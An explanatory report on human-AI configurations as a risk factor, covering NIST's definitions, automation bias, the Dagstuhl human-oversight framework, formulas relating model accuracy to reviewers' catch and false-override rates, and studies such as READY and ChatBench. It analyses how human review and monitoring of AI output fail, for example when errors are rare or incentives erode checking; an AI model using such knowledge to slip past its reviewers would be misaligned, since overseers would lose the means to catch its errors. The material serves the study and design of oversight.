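# Human-AI configuration as a risk factor: how the way people oversee and use AI systems changes their risk

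## What a human-AI configuration is and why it counts as a risk

A human-AI configuration is the way people and an AI system share a task. It covers who makes the decision, who checks it, and what the checker can see and stop. The term appears in US government guidance on AI risk, and it helps distinguish how often a model makes mistakes from what happens to people when it does. What happens to people depends heavily on the configuration.

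*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks CT scans of the head for fresh bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of hemorrhage. A hospital could use the same program, with the same error rate, in at least four ways.

The program could act alone, reading the scan and issuing the report. No doctor looks at the image unless the report calls for treatment. If the program misses a bleed, the patient goes home untreated. A false alarm may put a healthy person through an unnecessary procedure.

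The hospital could use the program to set the order in which radiologists read scans, while they still read every one. If the program misses a bleed, that scan waits behind dozens of normal ones. A false alarm delays another patient's scan. A less obvious danger is that radiologists may get used to reading the bottom of the queue quickly, which would move the hospital toward letting the program act alone without anyone having decided to do so.

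The program could serve as a second opinion, with its score on the screen while the radiologist reads the scan. A bleed the program misses then causes harm only if the radiologist also fails to report it, so this arrangement will often be safer. But it also allows an error that cannot happen when the program works alone. A radiologist who would have spotted the bleed unaided may see a low score and drop the finding. It may matter a good deal whether the interface shows the score before or after the radiologist has formed a view.

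The program could instead check the radiologist's work. The radiologist reports without help, and the program then compares the report with its own reading and flags any disagreement. If both miss a bleed, it goes undetected, as it would have without the program. False alarms take up the radiologist's time, and after enough of them the radiologist is no longer willing to look again. An overnight audit also comes too late for some patients.

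Gaube and colleagues list the risks of this task as missed findings, delayed diagnosis and unnecessary interventions. The proportions of these risks differ across the four arrangements, even though the program's score on a test set is the same in all of them.

A cruder system can also be more dangerous than an advanced one if people control it less closely. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, applied this idea in a framework it issued to its examiners in November 2026. Examiners may class a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal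 drafts (OCC, 2026). (The document calls AI "Super Intelligence," the federal government's current name for the technology.) National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes the framework's four tiers, which range from tools under full human control, with no exposure of sensitive data, to critical uses that are partly or fully autonomous. The tiers are illustrative and create no new requirements for banks.

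### NIST's two meanings

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, uses "human-AI configuration" in two senses, and readers of a policy document need to know which one applies.

The earlier sense of "human-AI configuration" is neutral. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, describes configurations in Appendix C as ranging from fully autonomous to fully manual. An AI system may make decisions by itself, defer them to a human expert, or give a human decision maker an additional opinion. None of these is a hazard in itself, and NIST says some systems, such as a model that improves video compression, may need no human oversight.

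According to the same appendix, the evidence was unsettled. In some conditions, such as perceptual judgments, the AI can amplify human biases, making the joint decision more biased than one made by the person or the AI alone. But the same kind of team can perform better overall if it is organized more carefully. NIST called for more research on how much power and incentive people have to challenge AI output, and suggested collecting data on how often and why people overrule systems in use.

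For organizations, the neutral sense of the term leads to useful documentation. In Govern 3.2, NIST asks for policies that define and differentiate roles and responsibilities in human-AI configurations and in oversight. *Map*, a chapter of the framework's companion Playbook, advises organizations to determine whether an application will support or replace human decision making, and to document who oversees it once it is running.

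In July 2024 NIST began using the term as the name of a risk. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) applies the framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks that these systems create or make worse, and the seventh is Human-AI Configuration. NIST defines this as "arrangements of or interactions between a human and an AI system" that can lead the person to inappropriately anthropomorphize the system or to experience algorithmic aversion, automation bias, over-reliance or emotional entanglement.

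This definition begins with the arrangement between the human and the AI system but identifies the risk only by what happens on the human side. A reviewer who sees that an output is wrong but has no way to stop it fits none of the five results. NIST's longer explanation mentions "misconfigurations" but does not develop the idea. In a footnote, NIST offers one possible grouping of the twelve risks into technical failures, misuse by humans and harms to society. It puts Human-AI Configuration under misuse, alongside weapons information and cyberattacks, though it notes that some risks belong to more than one group. "Misuse" poorly describes cases such as a tired radiologist accepting a wrong score.

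A better reason to treat the configuration as a separate risk is that NIST's profile distinguishes risks that arise from the model, from human behavior, and from interactions between the two. These interactions can also worsen other risks on the list. Much of the harm from confabulation, NIST's word for confident but false output, occurs when someone believes the output and acts on it, so automation bias makes confabulation more harmful.

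Both definitions still stood in early December 2026, though the neutral one is in the 2023 framework, which is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The plan did not list human-AI configurations for removal. In February 2026 a group of trade associations urged the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, to preserve the framework's core structure while it prepared "targeted modifications," according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). The web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* has a notice that the 2023 text is being revised, but no such notice for the 2024 profile. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the framework.

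### How reliance goes wrong

Algorithm aversion, which NIST calls "algorithmic aversion," is the rejection of AI output that is better than one's own judgment. For example, a radiologist who once saw an AI scan reader mistake a calcium deposit for blood may dismiss its next ten flags, including the correct ones. According to NIST, this happens because experts know their own field but may know little about how the AI system works, and so may deprive themselves and others of its benefits.

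Automation bias is excessive deference to an automated system, including accepting its errors. Here the radiologist notices a suspicious bright patch, sees a score of 2 percent and signs the scan off as normal. NIST expects deference to grow as systems become more complex and more reliable. Reliability has this effect because users have little reason to keep checking a program that is nearly always right.

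Over-reliance is a broader term than automation bias. It means accepting AI output when one should not, whatever the cause. A doctor at the end of a night shift who approves the last thirty draft reports without opening the images is over-relying on the program, even if they think poorly of it. NIST treats over-reliance as an example of automation bias, but distinguishing the two is useful because the remedies differ. Training on the program's weaknesses may help someone who trusts it too much, but it does not help someone who lacks the time to check its output.

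Anthropomorphizing means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. For example, a person might tell a chatbot a secret, assuming it will feel bound to keep it. A language model can encourage this by falsely claiming to be a person. NIST also reports commenters' complaint that the word "hallucination" anthropomorphizes AI.

Emotional entanglement is an attachment to an AI system that may harm the person who forms it. For example, someone might give up seeing friends to talk to a companion chatbot every evening. NIST covers it in a single sentence about negative psychological impacts. Stanford Law School's *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI* (2024) expanded on this part of the profile while the profile was still a draft. Unlike in the hospital, no one has the job of checking anything, and the only person in a position to notice a problem is the one who has formed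 the attachment.

### In, on and over the loop

An older shorthand describes arrangements by where a person stands relative to the "loop," the system's cycle of taking in information, deciding and acting. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to make payments. With a human in the loop, the agent prepares each transfer and waits for a clerk to approve it. With a human on the loop, the agent sends the payments itself while a clerk watches and can halt them. With a human over the loop, a manager limits the payment amounts, studies the weekly figures and changes the rules, but does not follow individual payments. Writers use these terms loosely, especially "over the loop," which some apply to what others call "on the loop."

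In practice, the arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If an inattentive clerk ignores a payment request, the payment is held up when the clerk is in the loop but goes through when the clerk is on the loop. A manager over the loop usually hears of the payment only after the money has gone. A clerk in the loop can also fail in a different way, by approving everything.

In each case, the reviewer is the person who checks an output or a proposed action and can accept, change or stop it. The label alone is little evidence that the reviewer is effective. The OCC's framework has a component on in-the-loop and on-the-loop controls. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, highlights the more demanding test for higher-consequence uses, which is whether staff have enough information, enough authority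 and the practical ability to intervene. The OCC's own document is a small example of why this test matters. The OCC discloses that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. There was therefore a human in the loop, but nobody outside the agency can tell from the disclosure whether the review took a week or ten minutes.

### The Dagstuhl framework

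In March 2026, Gaube, Langer, Miller and seventeen other researchers, from fields including computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, set out a fuller account of what an effective reviewer needs. It grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science conference center in Germany, and was partly a response to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

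Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a nurse who happens to notice an odd report isn't providing it, even if noticing the report saves a life. Oversight requires someone with the assignment, the training and a place in the organization from which to act. To intervene, that person must understand enough to recognize a problem and have the power to do something about it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a hospital cannot show that its oversight works by pointing to a signature on every report. Gaube and colleagues warn that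 badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

The framework divides any deployment into a task layer and an oversight layer. In the head-scan example, the task layer consists of the diagnosis to be made, the program, the radiologists or emergency doctors who use it, and the hospital's protocols and computer systems. The oversight layer consists of the job of catching diagnostic errors and workflow faults, the software that logs diagnoses for audit, the senior radiologist and clinical safety officers who do the checking, and the time and lines of communication the hospital gives them. Some systems have no people in the task layer, but the oversight layer must include them.

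One person can fill several of these roles. A radiologist who uses the program to reach a diagnosis belongs to the task layer, but also takes on an oversight role when correcting its output or reporting a run of strange results. Anyone who uses the program as a second opinion has both roles. The weakness of this arrangement is that the person checking the output also wants to get through their list of cases.

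Gaube and colleagues then split oversight by what it acts on:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a particular patient.
- **Systemic oversight** changes the system or the way people use it. A designer who tracks the program over many scans may see its accuracy drift and retrain it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. The example is a hospital compliance officer who draws on patient reports to order retraining. (The definition has this officer monitoring in real time, which sits oddly with an example that depends on reports coming in.)

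Even the most careful reviewer cannot catch some failures in real time. If the program misses slightly more bleeds in old patients than in young ones, no single scan will show it, so someone has to examine hundreds together. The levels of oversight also have to share information. A radiologist who keeps overriding the same kind of error can report it, a governance committee can restrict the program to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and notify the vendor.

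Overseers at every level follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Monitoring can fail because the relevant information never reaches them, or because they miss it or misread it. Intervention can fail because they lack the authority, skill or willingness to act, or because no workable action exists in the time they have. Automation bias and algorithm aversion fit mostly under misreading. The framework also covers the reviewer who has no means of stopping a bad output, a case that NIST's 2024 definition leaves out. It includes pressures from the employer too, such as productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly.

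Gaube and colleagues tried out the scheme by turning it into a template and filling it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a danger that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. That finding is useful, but it does not show that the template reduces harm, which is what counts by the framework's own definition. The researchers also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of many interacting agents.

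Effective oversight can aim at three results, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the scan reader rejects an image because the patient moved, a radiologist reads it instead and must know enough about the case to do so safely. The second, error detection, is harder because the system may give no sign that anything is wrong. The reviewer has to recognize a confident "no bleed" as a mistake and decide whether to override it. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer detects and corrects.

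Synergy means that people and AI together do better than either would alone. It requires the reviewer to correct the AI's wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone. A reviewer who overrides everything catches every error but also rejects every correct answer, so the false override rate also matters. This is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or blocks. Synergy is a stricter standard than augmentation, which requires only that people do better with the AI than without it, even if the AI would do better still by itself.

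The ranking is based on how good the joint result must be to meet each aim, and it is a poor guide to how hard the person's job is. A handover ranks low, but most people would find taking the wheel from an automated car within a few seconds harder than checking a report at a desk.

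## How to calculate the error of a model and its reviewer together

You can calculate how often a model and its reviewer end up with the right answer from the model's accuracy, the reviewer's catch rate and the reviewer's false override rate. The calculation explains how a careful reviewer can lower accuracy and how a better model can lead to more mistakes.

Suppose the head-scan program can give only two answers, bleed or no bleed. Let *a* be the program's accuracy, *d* the radiologist's catch rate and *f* the radiologist's false override rate. The final answer can be right in two ways. Either the program was right and the radiologist left its answer alone, which happens in a(1 − f) of all cases, or the program was wrong and the radiologist corrected it, which happens in (1 − a)d. So:

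joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) writes the same relation as the sum of "correct adherence" and "correct overriding." Rejecting a wrong answer guarantees choosing the right one only when there are two possible answers. With more than two, a radiologist may notice a mistake and replace it with another. The formula still works because *d* counts only corrected errors, but a high catch rate is harder to achieve.

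Review raises accuracy only if the errors it removes, (1 − a)d, outnumber the errors it adds, af. Rearranged, the condition is:

d/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the program is correct. If the program is 90% accurate, the odds are 9 to 1, so the radiologist must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 99% accuracy, the threshold rises to 99 times.

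### A worked example

In an invented example, a program reads 1,000 scans with 90% accuracy. A radiologist reviews its answers, correcting 30% of the wrong ones and wrongly changing 5% of the right ones. The radiologist therefore fixes 30 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones. Right answers fall from 900 to 885, so accuracy drops from 90% to 88.5%, even though a 5% false override rate sounds low.

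Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, but a hospital would not. Without review, the program makes 100 errors. With review, the radiologist corrects 30 of them, misses 70 and adds 45 new ones. Review therefore reduces expected harm if a missed program error does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrongly changed answer, which could easily be the case. The review is well worth having if the program's errors are mostly overlooked bleeds and the radiologist's wrong changes are mostly false alarms that lead to a second scan, but not if the wrong changes are mostly real bleeds that the radiologist dismissed. A hospital therefore needs *d* and *f* separately for scans with and without a bleed.

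The more accurate a program is, the fewer false overrides a reviewer can make before they outweigh the corrections. A program with 99% accuracy makes 10 errors in 1,000 scans. Even a radiologist who corrects all 10 raises accuracy only if they wrongly override fewer than 10 of the 990 right answers, a false override rate below about 1%.

A reviewer who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones changes both equally often, so *d* equals *f*. Review then cannot raise expected accuracy if the model is right more than half the time. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a person who accepts 70% of a model's answers at random, which lowers accuracy from the model's 70% to 58%.

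### Why the number of overrides is a poor guide

Organizations often track how many AI outputs their staff override because this is easy to count. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the count is a poor measure of final accuracy. Suppose a model gets seven out of ten answers right and a person overrides three of the ten. Final accuracy could be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on how many of the three overrides correct errors. The count is more useful at the extremes. Someone who overrides more than 20% of a 90% accurate model's answers will lower accuracy, because only 10% of the answers are wrong and so more than half of the overrides must be mistakes.

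Final accuracy alone can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether reviewers catch the model's errors, which matters for safety. In another of their hypothetical cases, two kinds of explanation each raise the accuracy of people working with a 70% accurate model from 50% to 60%. With one explanation, people accept 30% of the model's answers, catching every error but also rejecting 57% of the right answers. With the other, they accept 90% of the answers, catch no errors and reject 14% of the right ones.

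*d* and *f* also tend to rise and fall together, because a reviewer who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors and spoil more right answers, even without getting better at telling them apart. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory, a standard way of describing how people pick out a signal from noise, to distinguish between how well a person can tell right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice in general.

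The table below shows the size of this effect for a hypothetical reviewer of a program with 90% accuracy. The reviewer's suspicion of each answer follows a bell curve, centred 1.5 standard deviations higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The reviewer overrides any answer whose suspicion passes a cut-off, and only this cut-off changes between rows.

| Reviewer's cut-off | False override rate | Catch rate | Joint accuracy |
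|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 20% | 91.1% |
| Middle | 5% | 44% | 89.9% |
| Low | 20% | 74% | 79.4% |

The reviewer catches the most errors with the low cut-off, but accuracy is also lowest there. Telling staff to "be more critical" could therefore make results worse, unless missed errors are much more harmful than wrong changes.

Design features can also change both rates. In experiments with more than 1,500 participants, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations of the AI's suggestions improved results when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with minimal net gain. In the terms used here, the explanations lowered both *f* and *d*.

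### How a better model can make a worse team

Suppose a hospital replaces a program that is right 85% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time, and that its radiologists never change a right answer to a wrong one. They caught 60% of the old program's errors, for a joint accuracy of 94%. They trust the new program more and check it less, so they catch only 20% of its errors, and joint accuracy falls to 92%. In 1,000 scans, the number of wrong reports rises from 60 to 80. To match the old joint accuracy, the radiologists would have to catch 40% of the new program's errors.

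The idea that the most accurate model may not be the best partner goes back at least to *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020). In the paper's simplest case, a person either quickly accepts the AI's recommendation or takes longer to solve the problem unaided. The AI's accuracy then matters only in the cases where the person accepts its recommendation. A model may score higher overall because it improves on cases the person would have solved unaided anyway. The paper recommends training models to improve the whole team's performance.

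*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) accounts for how much effort a person puts into each project. A worker has limited capacity, so more effort on each project means fewer projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a larger and more capable AI always improves the joint result, because the worker shifts effort from checking to getting more done. If the worker overrates the AI, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the total output worse. If they underrate it, a better AI still helps, but by less. This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how often workers misjudge AI by enough to cause a loss. It does suggest that the hospital's mistake was letting trust grow faster than accuracy, rather than buying the better program.

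### Why the catch rate is not fixed

A reviewer's catch rate depends on the model, the cases and the working day, so a rate measured once may not hold later.

One reason is that errors become rare. If a model is 99% accurate, a radiologist who reviews its output on 50 scans a day sees an error every other day on average. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which analyzes the review of AI output in high-stakes work, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Checking very accurate output can therefore take more work per error found.

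Neglect can also be reasonable when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, a version of Claude Sonnet, on drafts written by AI. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as errors became more common. Almost every review checked either everything or nothing, and the switch came near the break-even error rate implied by the costs in its instructions. When the experimenters fixed the amount of checking, the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. People may not behave like this, but the experiment shows that a reviewer who is able to find errors can still catch none because checking isn't worth it.

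Paying people only for the accuracy of the finished work can make this worse. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models people who label data with an AI assistant and can submit its output without checking it. The final answer is wrong if the AI errs and the person misses it, which is the joint-accuracy formula with no false overrides. Under this kind of pay, the cost of keeping people at any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. If the AI errs once in 1,000 answers, careful checking changes the worker's result only once in 1,000 answers, so the extra pay for getting that one answer right has to cover the effort of checking all 1,000.

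Workload matters even when a reviewer is well paid and keen. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. AI-assisted development triples the number of applications, while better screening halves the error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half, so an agency that used to approve 40 harmful products out of 1,000 applications now approves 60 out of 3,000. If the agency doesn't add reviewers, the error rate may not stay halved for long.

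Finally, the reviewer and the model may find the same cases hard. A radiologist who is right on 90% of scans will not necessarily catch 90% of the program's errors. Suppose each would misread 100 of 1,000 scans when working alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, they share about ten, and the radiologist could catch about 90 of the program's 100 errors. If both misread the same faint bleeds and share 60 mistakes, the radiologist could catch only 40. To estimate *d*, a hospital must test its radiologists on the scans that its program gets wrong instead of using their general accuracy.

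### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Much of this argument is more than forty years old. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the people who run chemical plants and fly aircraft, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which are often the hardest and may have little to do with each other.

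One of these leftover tasks is to take over when the system fails. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may no longer be good at manual control. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do that. Handling a failure also takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

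The other leftover task is monitoring. Citing vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the display, but someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator write a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging whether those decisions are right, so Bainbridge called monitoring them "an impossible task."

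This argument only partly applies to a radiologist using a scan reader, who has the image, can study it for a few minutes and does not have to keep an industrial process stable. It fits better when a person watches an AI agent work through hundreds of routine steps. The point about skill applies to both. It led Bainbridge to suggest, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training. The paper's remedies include a short period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and systems that fail obviously. Deliberately raising the failure rate to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting the system.

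*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases people must work themselves to keep their skill from declining. The share is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate at which people gain skill from working through its failures, and γ is the rate at which skill erodes. If φ and γ are equal, people must work 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails one time in ten and 99% when it fails one time in a hundred, which leaves little for the AI to do. The basic model makes the strong assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. If they also learn from checking correct output, the required share is lower, but it still rises as the AI becomes more reliable unless checking a correct answer teaches as much as diagnosing a failure.

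### READY: choosing how much to review

So far the radiologist has checked every answer. A busy department may prefer to check only the doubtful ones, and it then needs to know how many to check. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) gives a method for calculating this. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and its developers work mainly at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models.

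The first step is to run an AI agent on representative cases with known answers and record, for each case, whether the agent was right and some signal of how doubtful its answer is. In the published test, the signal is the percentage confidence the agent states in its report.

Next comes the oversight policy, a rule for deciding which cases go to a person. Here the rule is a threshold: the organization accepts any answer at or above a certain confidence and sends the rest to review. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

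R = cA + (1 − c)h

In this formula, *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *A* is the agent's accuracy on those answers, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The letters differ from the paper's to avoid confusion with those above. *h* is the joint accuracy on the reviewed cases, so it depends on how often the agent was right on them as well as on the reviewer's *d* and *f*.

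The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus the share of cases reviewed times the cost of a review. READY picks the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target. If every review costs the same, this is the policy with the fewest reviews.

A threshold that works on one set of cases may have worked by luck. READY therefore keeps the threshold fixed and tests it on cases that weren't used to choose it. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability, not just the average, meets the target.

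### The clinical audit

Chatrath and colleagues tested READY on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audit cases. In one type of case, the agent must search a patient's hospital record and decide whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The four possible verdicts are yes, no, not enough data, and medically ambiguous. The team used the first half of the cases to choose thresholds and the second half for qualification. The target was 76%, but the team chose each threshold to reach 81% on the first half, as a safety margin. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with the margin, whereas only 46% would have qualified without it.

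The main result is that two systems with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases on its own and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. The table shows both systems and two others from the results of Chatrath and colleagues, with *h* set at 90%.

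| System | Accuracy alone | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Lowest *h* that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 needs less review because its stated confidence better predicts its errors. It gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% by chance. GLM-5.2 is among the most accurate systems on its own, but it fails to qualify because it sends so few cases to review that even a perfect reviewer could not raise the lower bound to 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro states only five different levels of confidence, and it met the margin only when people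 reviewed every case.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were nearly tied in accuracy on the half of the cases used to choose thresholds. On the held-out half, the paper's breakdown by verdict implies that Sonnet 5 was right in 75.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 69.3%. This gap explains part of Sonnet 5's higher reliability, but not the difference in review, because the thresholds were already fixed. The change between the two halves also shows how much figures from 375 cases can vary.

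### What READY assumes about the reviewer

No one reviewed the cases that the 16 systems sent to review. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of them would end up right, regardless of which system sent them or how many there were. They describe every result as conditional on this figure.

According to the published figures, Sonnet 5 sent 111 of the 375 held-out cases to review, after answering about 61 of them correctly and 50 wrongly. To meet the assumption that 90% of reviewed cases end up right, a reviewer who never changes a correct answer to a wrong one must fix 39 of the 50 errors, or 78%. A reviewer who makes six correct answers wrong must fix 90% of the errors. About 43 more errors were among the answers accepted without review, so even the reviewer who fixes 78% of the errors they see corrects only about 42% of all Sonnet 5's errors.

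Qualifying at 76% requires much less of the reviewer. If the reviewers made no false overrides, Sonnet 5's would need to catch about 28% of the errors in the reviewed cases, and GPT-5.4's about 56%. This comparison may be more useful because it shows which system could more easily qualify with a mediocre reviewer.

The comparison of review burdens depends heavily on *h*. When Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with *h* at 80%, Sonnet 5 needed review for 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 for 68.8%. With a perfect reviewer, the figures were 25.6% and 27.2%, so the difference nearly disappeared. The assumed *h* also kept every policy in the test from exceeding 90% reliability, and for a target of 85% every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to review.

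The best available clue to whether reviewers could be right 90% of the time comes from the source of the cases. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had two clinicians independently judge the same 25 cases, and they agreed on 80% of the verdicts. Two people who are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 80%, so the assumption is only just possible, and 25 cases are very few. Agreement was lower on the cases where AI models disagreed with each other. If those resemble the low-confidence cases that READY sends to review, 90% looks optimistic.

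The clinicians also had an easier job than a real reviewer. They worked from reports in which three AI systems had already pulled out the evidence, rather than searching the patient records themselves. The same three systems produced the answer key, by majority vote in nearly all cases. In a 75-case check, all three systems agreed on 46 cases, and the clinicians agreed with them on all 46. That is reassuring about the medical reasoning, but the clinicians would also have missed any evidence that all three systems overlooked. Two of the three, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the 16 systems tested.

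A constant *h* leaves out most of what makes catch rates vary. Chatrath and colleagues note that a stricter policy may send people harder cases. It also changes their workload. But errors would not be rare among the reviewed answers, which may help by giving the reviewer good reason to look for them. About 45% of the answers that Sonnet 5 sent to review were wrong, compared with 25% of all its answers. An experiment would be needed to show whether this outweighs the difficulty of the cases.

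Other planning models make different assumptions about the reviewer's accuracy. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always right, to study the effect of thresholds alone. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the US food-assistance program, varies the share of real errors flagged by the AI that reviewers fix. With AI-guided review alone, 17 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors if reviewers fix 60% of these errors, and 21 reach it if reviewers fix all of them. When the program combines AI-guided and ordinary review, errors that reviewers fail to fix do more damage than errors that the AI fails to flag, because only unflagged cases can still get an ordinary review later.

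Laboratory experiments and coding agents' usage records provide measured catch rates for other tasks, but a hospital that wants to use READY would do better to measure its own clinicians' catch rate. It could have them review a sample of the low-confidence cases, compare their verdicts with an answer key written without AI help, and set *h* to the lower end of the resulting estimate instead of 90%.

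## Tests that compare a model alone with people using it

READY measured 16 AI systems but made assumptions about how well their reviewers would perform. Other studies have people work with a model and score what they produce together. The fullest design compares a person alone, the model alone, and a person with the model on the same tasks.

Researchers need scores for people without the model, the model alone, and people with the model to tell augmentation from synergy, so meta-analyses of human-AI combinations look for experiments that measure all three. If the people without the model can use other resources, such as a search engine, the gain from adding the model is its uplift. Ordinary benchmarks leave out the difference between how the model scores alone and how people score with it.

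A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, each worded carefully and in full, often with the possible answers listed. People rarely ask chatbots questions this way. Someone asking about a loan may forget to mention the arrangement fee, or may ask for the monthly payment when they need to know the total cost. The model may then answer the question correctly without telling them what they need to know. Even when the model gives a good answer, the person still has to understand it, believe it and act on it.

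### ChatBench

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, into conversations. The questions covered physics, moral judgment and three levels of mathematics. Online workers answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it as they liked. They earned $5 plus 10 cents for each right answer. The published data contain 7,336 conversations, including some from pilots, and the main results come from 650 workers. To test the models alone, the researchers asked each model every question 50 times.

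Chang and colleagues randomly assigned workers to one of two versions of the test. In the answer-first version, workers attempted each question themselves before opening the chat, which shows how the model changed the same person's answer. But people don't usually commit to an answer before asking a chatbot, and doing so could change how they use it. In the direct-to-AI version, workers could use the chatbot at once. This is closer to ordinary use, but the aided and unaided answers to each question came from different people.

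Tested alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher on average than Llama-3.1-8b. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points in the direct-to-AI version and 5 points in the answer-first version. An organization that looked only at the benchmark would greatly overestimate how much it would lose on questions like these by choosing the smaller model.

On the mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama did about as well as Llama alone. Users seem to have made the task harder for both models by asking vaguer questions, but they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes to catch.

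The model's accuracy on a question was also a poor guide to whether people using it would get that question right. Across questions, the correlation between the two was about 0.45, so the model's accuracy accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in people's accuracy. Few people answered each question, which adds noise, but Chang and colleagues calculate that noise alone would have left the correlation at 0.88 or higher. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation only to 0.55 in the answer-first version and 0.63 in the direct-to-AI version.

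To find out what went wrong, the researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o alone answered correctly all 50 times but that a person using it got wrong. There were over 300 such conversations. One might guess that the person had ignored a correct answer, but GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. In most of these conversations the user's opening message was not a close copy of the question, and users often left out information that the model needed. (GPT-4o also did the sorting of conversations, so these shares are approximate.)

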